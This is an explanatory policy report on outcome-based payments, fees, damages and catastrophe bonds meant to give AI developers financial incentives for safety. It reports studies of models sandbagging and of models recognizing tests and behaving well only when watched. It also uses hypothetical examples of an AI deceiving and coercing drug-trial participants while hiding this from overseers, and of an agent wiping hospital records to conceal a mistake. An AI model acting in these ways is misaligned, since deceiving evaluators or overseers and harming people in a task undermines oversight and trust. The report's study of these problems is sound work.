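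In 2025, AISI tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging Detection* reports that the second team could not do so reliably. Training a model briefly on a correct example restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so it is a poor way to detect sandbagging. It could still work well for a payer, who wants to know the most a model can do and does not need to know why an earlier score was lower.

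Models can also often recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and the 50% expected from guessing.

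Developers report the same problem in system cards, which describe a model's pre-release tests. According to the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), about 13% of the model's conversations with an automated auditor included a remark that it might be in a test. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so many such remarks in early testing that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

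A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters most in tests of behavior, where it might behave well only because it thinks somebody is watching. In a capability test, recognition lowers the score only if the model also has some reason to do badly. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations makes recognition less likely, but it is little help in capability tests because very few real users ask a model to take over a company's network.

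### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Instead of testing for dangerous capabilities, a payer might choose a benchmark described as a test of safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether such benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to combine them into one capability score. This score explained about three-quarters of the variation in the standard tests. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on the capability score.

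For many benchmarks, the two rankings were very similar. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgment. It was much weaker for some others, including tests of resistance to jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe because they had more of that knowledge.

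If the Treasury paid $1 million per point on TruthfulQA, Tarn could earn $10 million by releasing a larger model that scored ten points higher, without doing any safety work. The Treasury could instead pay only for gains beyond those it expects from capability. Suppose each point of capability usually comes with 0.8 points on the safety benchmark. If Tarn's new model gains ten points of capability and nine on the benchmark, capability accounts for eight, and the Treasury would pay for the remaining one. Tarn could still cheat by making its model look less capable.

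A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer whatever the reason, but developers already have strong reasons to make their models more capable, so the public would get the safety that comes with capability without paying for it. A correlation between capability and benchmark scores shows that most of the differences in score among existing models follow capability, though safety work may still affect the scores.

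Researchers can build safety benchmarks whose scores don't simply rise with model size. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether a model knows the truth separately from whether it will lie under pressure. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. That makes the honesty score a better candidate for payment, though it could become less reliable once developers had a financial reason to train for it.

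### A public ranking that was easier to game than it looked

ZEW's proposal relies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors type whatever they like, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A ranking based on these votes seems harder to manipulate than a score on a fixed set of questions, because developers cannot know the questions in advance and voters do not know whose model they are choosing.

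Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and the random error in each rating was typically about 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high by luck alone.

Large developers also received more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of it, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. In an experiment, training on such data improved a model's results on similar questions by up to 112%. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could submit several versions. But the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta first entered ranked second, while the publicly released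 version later ranked 32nd. A payer would need to register the exact model before testing and count every version tested.

### Capability as a multiplier

Capability assessments have advantages that the other indicators lack. Outsiders can repeat many of them. Zero Energy took months to build, but running a model on it costs a few hundred dollars. Assessments can also produce results before a model is released. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra at that stage, when nobody could yet have misused it and there were no near misses to count.

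These advantages are most useful if the payer combines the capability score with another indicator, because expected harm is the probability that something goes wrong multiplied by the damage it would do. Red-team and security tests help estimate the probability, and capability assessments help estimate the damage.

Suppose the Treasury starts with $50 million a year for Tarn and subtracts an amount for each percentage point of red-team attempts that succeed on a hidden test. The amount is $1 million if the model's dangerous capabilities are low, $3 million if they are high and $10 million if they are critical. With r as the success rate in percentage points and M as the multiplier, the payment in millions of dollars is

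50 − M × r.

| Capability | M | Payment if r = 4 | Payment if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | $46 million | $49 million |
| High | 3 | $38 million | $47 million |
| Critical | 10 | $10 million | $40 million |

Cutting the success rate from 4% to 1% earns Tarn $3 million if its model is fairly harmless and $30 million if it is extremely dangerous. The Treasury should charge Tarn a fee when the formula gives a negative amount. For example, Tarn would owe $30 million if an extremely dangerous model had a success rate of 8%. If the payment stopped at zero instead, Tarn would gain nothing by cutting the rate from 8% to 5%.

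The multiplier has to apply to the deduction, because if the Treasury multiplied the bonus instead, Tarn could earn more by building a more dangerous model.

The formula also helps to judge whether safeguards are keeping up. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about 4.8. If Astra could do more than 4.8 times as much damage as Sol, the product of potential damage and the share not refused would have risen despite the better safeguards. Sol never solved Zero Energy and Astra always did, but no test score can be converted into a ratio of damages. The Treasury would have to set the multipliers by judgment, and an honest choice could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

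Tarn would also have a reason to hide what its model can do. With a success rate of 4%, getting the Treasury to classify a critical model as high would be worth $28 million to Tarn. With a success rate of 1%, it would be worth only $7 million, so a developer with good safeguards has less to gain by hiding capabilities. The Treasury could remove much of the temptation by treating every new model as critical until its own testers, with full access and ample computing power, had tried hard to show that the model was critical and failed.

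## Pricing the risk itself: near-miss damages, expert surveys and catastrophe bonds

Some proposals try to estimate the risk of catastrophe directly in dollars and charge developers that amount. The Treasury cannot get this figure, or a probability of catastrophe, by multiplying a red-team score by a capability score. A jury could estimate the amount after a near miss, a panel of experts could do so every year, or investors could do so by deciding what return they want for bearing the risk.

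If the estimate of the risk were right, the charge would give a developer the full incentive to reduce it, at a price the developer could afford. Suppose Tarn has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $10 billion a year. If Tarn paid a fee of that size and then halved its risk, the fee would fall by $5 billion, which is what the reduction is worth to the public. A bonus for a clean record would have to be $5 trillion to give the same incentive. But the fee only works if it changes with the risk, which nobody can observe.

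### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because afterwards the developer may be unable to pay the damages or there may be no working court. When a smaller harm suggests that things could have gone much worse, the court would award the victim punitive damages on top of the usual compensation for their loss.

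Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would receive a hundredth of that, or $20 million, on top of the $100,000 for their own harm.

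Equal shares make sense there because all the victims suffered the same harm in the same way. For other cases, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff receives:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

- **N** is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for. The court estimates it from what a reasonable person would have known when the developer trained or deployed the system.
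- **CP** is the plaintiff's own loss, and **CT** is all the harm that the system could be expected to cause and the developer could pay for. CP/CT is therefore the plaintiff's share of the ordinary harm.
- **EP** is an elasticity. It measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when the developer takes precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
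- **EA** is the average elasticity over all the harms the developer could pay for.

Suppose a Tarn agent wipes a hospital's records to hide a mistake, and the hospital loses $20 million. The court puts N at $10 billion and CT at $200 million, so CP/CT is 0.1. It finds that precautions against this kind of injury do half as much against catastrophe as precautions against the average injury, so EP/EA is 0.5. The punitive damages are

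$10 billion × 0.1 × 0.5 = $500 million.

Tarn would pay $520 million in all. Injuries more closely related to catastrophe would carry more than their share of the punitive damages, so the total would come to about N across all the expected cases.

### What happens when the warning signs disappear

In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil worries that a developer might eliminate the small harms, or "iron out all the practically compensable cases", without reducing the catastrophic risk. He also concedes that some kinds of catastrophe may have no near misses, in which case his scheme would give developers too little reason to prevent them.

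He addresses the first problem with the elasticities and the fixed sum N. Suppose Tarn halves its ordinary harm from $200 million to $100 million by fixing billing errors that have nothing to do with catastrophe. Those errors had an elasticity near zero, so fixing them saves Tarn almost nothing in punitive damages. N is still $10 billion, and the court now spreads it over half as much harm, so each remaining dollar of injury carries an average of $100 in punitive damages instead of $50. Because the total stays the same, Tarn can lower its expected punitive damages only by lowering N.

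This works as long as someone is likely to sue. If Tarn prevented every injury that a court could compensate, there would be no plaintiff and no damages, however dangerous its models were. Damages can also be too low when a case is possible but unlikely, because Tarn can't pay more than the $50 billion it owns. If the chance of a case were one in ten, a court would have to award $100 billion to charge Tarn $10 billion on average. The chance of a case has to be at least N divided by what Tarn can pay, so here it must be at least 20%. If Tarn's risk of catastrophe were 1% instead of 0.2%, N would be $50 billion, and a case would have to be certain. If the risk were 2%, even a certain case would not be enough. The formula therefore gives the most dangerous developers the least adequate incentive. Penalties after a catastrophe have the same weakness, but more severely.

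Weil told AXRP that developers would not have to lose any lawsuits to become careful, because expecting to lose would be enough. That is right about deterrence in general, but a developer that knows it can lose only $50 billion will not expect to lose more. For cases where warnings are unlikely, Weil suggests making developers buy liability insurance, with coverage that grows with their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to pay premiums as soon as it deployed a model, and would have to persuade an insurer more cautious than itself that the model was safe.

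American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to allow awards many times larger than the victim's loss. The punitive damages are 200 times the loss in the drug trial example and 25 times in the hospital example. Weil believes state courts could change most of this but told AXRP not to expect them to. Legislatures could also change it, although constitutional limits on large awards might still apply.

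Experts may also disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. If the hospital's expert puts it at 1 in 500 and Tarn's expert puts it at 1 in 50,000, the award is either $500 million or $5 million. Weil replies that juries do not have to be precise as long as they are not biased in one direction. This is hard to rely on, because without any catastrophes to compare with the verdicts, nobody could tell whether juries were biased. He also replies that every program to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how a particular system failed. This second reply is a good one, and it applies to every payment basis in this field.

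### A fee set by surveying experts

Cristian Trout has proposed replacing the jury with a survey. AI developers would have to join a government scheme that insured them against losses no private insurer would cover. Each would pay a fee based on its own risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers themselves.

Trout recommends using the fees to match contributions to safety research, through a scheme called quadratic financing. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions to it. If five developers each give a project $1 million, it receives $25 million, of which $20 million comes from the fees. If only one developer contributes, giving $5 million, the project gets no match. The matching money therefore goes mainly to research that several developers want and that each would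 otherwise leave the others to fund.

Trout argues that a survey would use people's private knowledge better than the alternatives and show developers more clearly which risks to reduce to lower their fees. A jury's verdict is a vaguer guide, since it concerns one accident and may come years after the decision that caused it. Unlike Weil's damages, the fee does not depend on an injury, so a developer can't escape it by removing the warning signs, and it covers catastrophes that would give no warning. It is also collected yearly, while the developer can still pay. However, the panel setting the fee may have only general impressions to rely on, whereas a jury has a real failure to examine.

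The Treasury can't check the experts' answers against the truth, so the survey must give them another reason to answer honestly. Trout proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT introduced in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and estimates what share of the other experts will give each possible answer. Experts are then rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

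Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, set out the full score. For an expert who gives answer j, it is

ln(xⱼ/yⱼ) + Σₖ xₖ ln(pₖ/xₖ).

Here xₖ is the share of experts who gave answer k, yₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, and pₖ is this expert's own prediction. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than the experts predicted. The second part is never above zero, and equals zero only if the expert predicted the shares exactly.

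Suppose the Treasury asks 20 experts whether Tarn's yearly risk of catastrophe is closer to 0.5% or 0.1%. Eight say 0.5%, and each predicts that half the panel will agree. Twelve say 0.1%, and each predicts that a fifth of the panel will say 0.5%.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40% | 28.9% | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.31 |
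| 0.1% | 60% | 66.3% | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

The minority wins because its answer was more common than the panel had predicted. The 20 experts' scores add up to zero, so the Treasury can pay the winners with money it withholds from the losers.

Given what the 12 experts believed before the results, honesty was their better choice. One of them expected 20% of the panel to say 0.5%, and knew that those people would predict a much higher share. She therefore expected the average prediction for 0.5% to be above 20%, which would make that answer less common than predicted. She expected to score about 0.09 for honestly answering 0.1% and about −0.18 for answering 0.5%. She lost only because more people disagreed with her than she expected.

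Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain that this reasoning depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. The proof also assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and that the group is too large for one person to affect the averages. A panel on AI catastrophe would probably violate both assumptions, because few people have the expertise and those who do disagree about fundamentals. The method also only rewards experts for saying what they believe, so it doesn't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

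### Why a survey worth billions is different

Suppose the Treasury multiplies the panel's average estimate by $5 trillion to set Tarn's fee. If eight experts answer 0.5% and 12 answer 0.1%, the average is 0.26% and the fee is $13 billion. If one expert switches from 0.5% to 0.1%, the average falls by 0.02 percentage points and the fee falls by $1 billion.

Tarn therefore has a strong incentive to influence the panel, and the scoring may not stop it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that the Truth Serum has dishonest equilibria that score at least as well as honesty. In an equilibrium, no expert gains by changing only their own answer. If all 20 experts agree to say 0.1% and to predict that everyone else will, each scores zero. Honest experts also score zero on average, so the panel loses nothing by colluding, and Tarn's fee drops from $13 billion to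 $5 billion.

On a small panel, an expert might gain by breaking such an agreement. If all 20 experts had predicted that 1% of the panel would answer 0.5%, a single answer of 0.5% would make up 5% of the total and score ln 5, about 1.6. But the Treasury's prize for a high score would have to be worth more than whatever Tarn was offering for a low estimate. Even without colluding, each developer on the panel would have a reason to give itself a low risk and its rivals a high one.

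Tests of the method have involved much smaller incentives to lie. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized, 24 of them invented. Some people earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. Among them, those who could also win $25 for a high Truth Serum score claimed fewer of the invented items than a control group that had no reason to exaggerate. This is a good result, but a participant who claimed all 24 invented items would have earned only $2.40 from them.

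Frank and colleagues had several thousand people flip coins in private and paid them a cent for every head they reported. Without the Truth Serum, 43% of the reported flips were tails. With it, the share rose to 47%, so a little over half of the apparent cheating disappeared. People in the Truth Serum group knew only that an algorithm was judging their honesty and saw no scores. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people their scores as they answered did not significantly change which numbers they reported. Knowing that they were being judged may therefore have caused much of the improvement. Frank and colleagues also kept the formula secret in case people exploited it. A government could hardly do the same with a formula that sets a billion-dollar fee.

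Two later preregistered studies were less favorable. *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022) could not reproduce an earlier finding that the method changes people's answers to questions about themselves. In *Does Truth Pay?*, a study of 877 people, the researchers expected participants under the Truth Serum to be more willing than others to agree with socially undesirable statements. They were less willing, and the study concludes that its results cast "serious doubt" on the method. Estimating a risk is different from admitting to bad behavior, so neither study settles whether Trout's survey would work. But a government would be relying on the method at much higher stakes than researchers have tested.

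### What banks did when their own estimates set the charge

Banks provide better evidence about large stakes. Regulators require them to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Capital is expensive, so the requirement works like a fee on risk. Under the Basel II rules of 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower estimate reduced the capital they needed.

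Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that chose this option. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years some of a bank's estimates affected its capital and others did not. Two banks could therefore estimate the same firm's chance of default in the same year, with the estimate affecting capital at only one of them.

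The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. If regulators had used actual default rates instead, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans. Banks understated the risk most when they had the most to gain, for example because they were short of capital. Yet they charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the real risk.

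This happened under close supervision. Before regulators would approve a model, a bank had to show that it had used it internally for at least three years, and it had to check the model against actual results every year. Behn and colleagues do not think the banks committed outright fraud. They found no sign that banks lowered their risk estimates for existing borrowers when the rules changed, so an inspector looking for altered numbers would probably have found none. The understatement appeared mainly in new loans, where banks had more discretion over their models.

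*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines how large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada reported their trading risk. Each bank states a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate bank should exceed its figure 0.63 times a quarter on average. The banks in the study did so 0.09 times a quarter in the calm years from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 times in the crisis years from 2007 to 2009. The average across both periods was 0.54, which on its own looks like honest reporting.

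When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it also exceeded its stated loss 1.17 more times in the next quarter, about triple the usual number. Weak banks find it hardest to raise new capital, so they gain the most from reporting a low risk now and accepting a possible penalty later. Begley and colleagues found that this effect was stronger when the financial system was under stress, which made the reports least informative when regulators most needed them.

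The penalties also had an unintended effect. Regulators became stricter once a bank had exceeded its stated loss five times in a year. Banks just past that threshold went on to exceed their stated losses almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just below it. They had already borne much of the burden of stricter treatment, so they had less to lose from underreporting again.

An AI developer has the same temptation to understate its risk, and more freedom to do so. If Tarn's fee depended on its own estimate and it understated a true $10 billion by as much as the German banks did, it would save $2.2 billion to $2.9 billion a year. It would be most tempted when it was running out of money, which is also when it might cut back on safety. Bank regulators eventually saw how many borrowers defaulted, but the Treasury would have no catastrophes to count. It could still compare what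 a developer tells the government with the figures the developer uses for its own decisions, as Behn and colleagues did when they used interest rates to expose the banks.

### Bonds that pay investors to bear the risk

Investors have no obvious reason to underestimate a risk that they are paid to bear. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a catastrophe defined in the contract occurs, some or all of the money pays for the damage, and the investors lose it.

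The coupon has to cover investors' expected annual loss and compensate them for uncertainty. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the money in the bond. For the uncertainty, they add four to six times that amount, because existing bonds have paid about two to five times the expected loss, and bonds covering risks that nobody can model well pay the highest multiples. The coupon is then between 2% + 4 × 2% = 10% and 2% + 6 × 2% = 14%.

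They suppose that five leading developers would each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million together. Dividing that total by the coupon gives the cover it would buy, which they round to between $350 million and $500 million.

| | 10% coupon | 14% coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments by five developers | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cover for a catastrophe | $500 million | $357 million |
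| Expected loss per year (2%) | $10 million | $7 million |
| Payment for uncertainty | $40 million | $43 million |

This is very little money for the companies concerned. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate it takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes. The cover is also small. Even $500 million is a ten-thousandth of a $5 trillion catastrophe, and a third of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Reti and Weil call their figure a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, particularly if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

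Each developer's coupon would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices, so that developers with safer practices would pay less. If Tarn has $100 million of cover and improves its rating enough to lower its coupon from 14% to 10%, it saves $4 million a year, which might pay for a few engineers. With ten times as much cover, it would save $40 million a year, which is still small compared with the cost of delaying a model.

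The index would need the same indicators as any other outcome-based payment. Reti and Weil expect to build it from the work of evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and AISI. If Tarn can tailor its systems to a red-team test or keep its weak ones out of a security test, it can lower its coupon, just as it could game any other payment based on those indicators. Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating and suggest that an industry consortium might run it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued risky mortgage securities also paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings proved far too generous.

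Investors could improve on the index if they did their own checking. They would have money at risk, and developers would have to publish more about their safety to attract them. The price of the bonds would then contain information that the index lacked. But a probability would be hard to infer from that price, because most of the coupon compensates investors for uncertainty. If investors became more nervous and wanted six times the expected loss instead of four, the coupon would rise from 10% to 14%. A payer who treated the coupon as a measure of risk would conclude that the developer had become 40% more dangerous, even though nothing about it had changed.

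Reti and Weil suggest that a lack of buyers at plausible prices might show that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also show that investors disliked the contract. An AI catastrophe would probably send technology shares down, so the bonds would lose money just when investors' other holdings did. Bond prices also can't reflect the risk of human extinction, because investors have no reason to ask for a higher coupon to cover an outcome in which they would be dead.

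The contract must also define what counts as a catastrophe. It could pay out after a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could pay out after a measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, which would be fast but might not cover the disaster that actually happened. Or it could pay out when losses across the whole industry passed a threshold, which avoids arguments about who was responsible but spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them. Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two, so that the money would be set aside after a measurable event and a court would later release it.

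### What insurers were doing in 2026

In 2026, most large insurers were trying to avoid AI risk, so their premiums gave the Treasury little help in pricing it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from their policies that year. It cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer's wording excluded any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder would lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was used.

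AIG had permission to exclude AI but said that it had no current plans to use its new wording. The trade press nevertheless reported a steady move towards exclusions. In August, Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described insurers preparing to exclude AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Many other policies did not mention AI at all, which Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, warned could lead to disputes over claims. In October, Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported that the head of the insurance broker Marsh wanted a more careful approach and said that broad exclusions could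 create "real confusion and uncertainty".

A few insurers did set prices, and some tested what they were insuring. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after evaluating it, and that Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their AI before offering cover. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) points out that insurers can red-team an AI system quite cheaply, whereas nobody could stress-test a working nuclear plant. His employer sells such insurance, so he has an interest in the method's success, but he is right that tests can replace some of the missing claims history.

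None of this puts a price on catastrophe. The specialist policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer and cover failures such as a tool giving wrong answers. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, which was small even compared with the lawsuits it already faced. The Treasury might learn from the premiums for these policies how often a chatbot misleads customers, but it would learn almost nothing about loss of control.

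Trout would prefer developers to buy his compulsory catastrophe insurance from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because such an insurer could not be an independent check. In a mutual, Tarn would help pay for Heron's accidents, so it would have a reason to look closely at Heron's safety. Developers also understand one another's systems better than any government panel does. But because they are rivals, they might be reluctant to open those systems to each other. They might also readily agree on low premiums for everyone.

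Nuclear power offers some evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster. According to Trout, nuclear insurers had estimated by the 1970s that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government study at the time estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. The insurers had very little data but their own money at stake, and their estimate turned out to be right to within a factor of ten. A payer probably couldn't hope for better accuracy with AI, and an error of that size would turn Tarn's correct fee of $10 billion into $1 billion or $100 billion.

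## Writing the payment rule and checking the results

Once a payer has chosen its indicators, it needs a rule that sets payments based on test results. The fullest proposal so far is ZEW's plan for milestone prizes, set out in *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse and Valet, 2024). Under this plan, the EU would announce a series of safety milestones and pay a prize to the first developer to reach each one. A milestone might be a certain rate of factual accuracy when users explicitly ask for facts. Developers who miss one prize could still compete for the next, and the prizes would grow as the milestones got harder.

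Each milestone would also require the model to remain useful. Red teams would measure safety, and a public ranking such as Chatbot Arena could measure general performance.

To decide how large a prize should be, the EU would ask some of the registered developers what the smallest prize is that would make them compete, and what they would pay for a graphics chip of the kind used to train AI. Each developer would then get chips at the price named by the developer whose answer about the prize was closest to its own. If developers that need larger prizes also value chips more, exaggerating the prize it needs would make Tarn overpay for chips.

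This may not be enough to keep Tarn honest. Suppose exaggerating costs it an extra $15,000 on each of 100 chips, or $1.5 million. If its answer raises the prize by $10 million and it has a one-in-five chance of winning, its expected winnings rise by $2 million, for a net gain of $500,000. The rule as described also rewards understating, which would get Tarn cheap chips, although a smaller prize would offset some of the gain. Rehse and Valet concede that developers might collude, but they consider a rough estimate good enough and would rather set prizes too high than too low. That is reasonable if the tests are sound, but otherwise a larger prize also increases the reward for faking.

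### Are the milestones hard to game?

Rehse and Valet expect red-teaming by many people with different approaches to be "relatively robust and unlikely to be gameable", and they say much the same about Chatbot Arena. Months later, in 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed that developers could game Chatbot Arena by entering many private versions and publishing the best. In the ZEW scheme, a developer could use an inflated ranking to hide that its safer model had become less useful.

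The claim about red-teaming is more convincing, because it is harder to fit a model to many testers' habits than to one team's. But however many testers there are, a developer can still train on old prompts and keep its riskiest products out of the test. A large crowd may also contain few effective testers, as Gray Swan's competition did.

Paying only the first developer to reach a milestone also rewards luck, as well as speed in an industry that already has too much reason to hurry. Suppose a milestone requires a failure rate of 5% or less in 400 trials. A model with a true failure rate of 6% has about a 23% chance of passing. If its developer can enter five times, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 74%. The EU would need to limit entries or require a second, longer test before paying.

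### Conditions that come before any payment

A payer should make access and full reporting conditions of payment instead of awarding points for them. If refusing a test cost Tarn $5 million and a bad result cost it $30 million, Tarn would refuse any test it expected to do badly on.

Developers sometimes refuse to submit their models for testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A developer in a payment scheme should get nothing for a model it withholds. If the scheme also charges fees for bad results, the payer should give an untested model the worst possible score and collect a deposit beforehand, so that the developer can't escape the fee by leaving the scheme.

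Access has to include unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Tarn should also register the exact version it submits and keep last year's model available for comparison.

The penalty for breaking a condition should depend on how serious the breach is. If reporting a near miss one day late cost Tarn its whole payment, an engineer who noticed the delay would have a strong reason never to report the near miss. The Treasury should withhold the whole payment only for deliberate concealment or refused access.

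### Choosing what to pay for by degree

**One indicator or several.** Averaging several scores lets a developer make up for a serious weakness with a strength elsewhere. Suppose Tarn scores 90 out of 100 on red-teaming and 30 on security, while Heron scores 60 on both. Both average 60, but a thief who steals Tarn's model can remove the safeguards that earned the 90. If payment depended on the lower of the two scores, Tarn would be paid for a 30 and Heron for a 60, and Tarn could raise its payment only by improving security. A simpler approach is to require a minimum level of security and pay for each point on the red-team score, at a higher rate for more dangerous models.

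A single threshold at a 5% failure rate pays nothing extra to a developer that goes from 4% to 1%, and a developer that starts at 20% has little hope of reaching it. A slope, which pays the same amount for each percentage point of reduction, gives both a reason to improve. It also makes luck less important, because one extra failure in 400 trials changes the payment by a quarter of the amount paid per point, while under a threshold it can decide whether the developer is paid at all.

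Paying for a developer's level of safety rewards safety it already had, while paying for improvement favors developers with bad records. If the payer reset the baseline every year, a lasting one-point improvement at $5 million per point would earn $5 million only once. If the payer measured each developer before announcing the scheme and kept that baseline for three years, the same improvement would earn $15 million. Developers could not perform badly on purpose to get an easy baseline, because they would not know one was being set.

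### Two developers and a $100 million pool

Suppose the Treasury has $100 million for Tarn and Heron. Last year both failed 10% of trials on a public red-team test and 10% on a hidden one. This year Tarn fails 4% on the public test and 5% on the hidden test. Heron fails 2% on the public test but 9% on the hidden test.

The Treasury could divide the whole pool in proportion to improvement. On the public test, Tarn improved by six points and Heron by eight, so Tarn would get 6/14 of the money. Alternatively, the Treasury could pay each developer $5 million per point of improvement and keep what is left. Neither developer can improve by more than ten points, so the total can't exceed $100 million.

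The table gives the payments in millions of dollars. The last two rows add a cap and a usefulness requirement to the fixed price.

| Rule | Tarn, public test | Heron, public test | Tarn, hidden test | Heron, hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the whole pool | 42.9 | 57.1 | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| $5 million per point | 30 | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| With a cap of $20 million each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| With the cap and a usefulness requirement | 20 | 8 | 20 | 2 |

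The choice of test matters most. Heron earns more than Tarn on the public test, but Tarn earns five times as much as Heron on the hidden test under either of the first two rules.

Dividing the whole pool would also make the Treasury pay out $100 million even if Tarn improved by only half a point and Heron by a tenth. Each developer would earn more when the other did badly, so neither would want to share a useful safety technique. At a fixed price, helping Heron would not reduce Tarn's payment.

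**Sampling error.** Tarn's 5% failure rate means 20 failures in 400 independent hidden trials, and Heron's 9% means 36. The standard error of a failure rate p is √(p(1 − p)/400), which is 1.1 points for Tarn and 1.4 for Heron. The 95% margins are about twice as large, so Tarn's real rate is probably between 3% and 7%, and Heron's between 6% and 12%. At $5 million per point, the margins are about $11 million for Tarn and $14 million for Heron.

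The Treasury can be fairly confident that Tarn's model is safer than Heron's on this test, because if the two were equally safe, luck would produce a four-point gap less than 3% of the time. But it can't be confident that Heron improved at all. If Heron's real rate were still 10%, and the Treasury paid for lucky results but charged nothing for unlucky ones, Heron could expect about $3 million for doing nothing.

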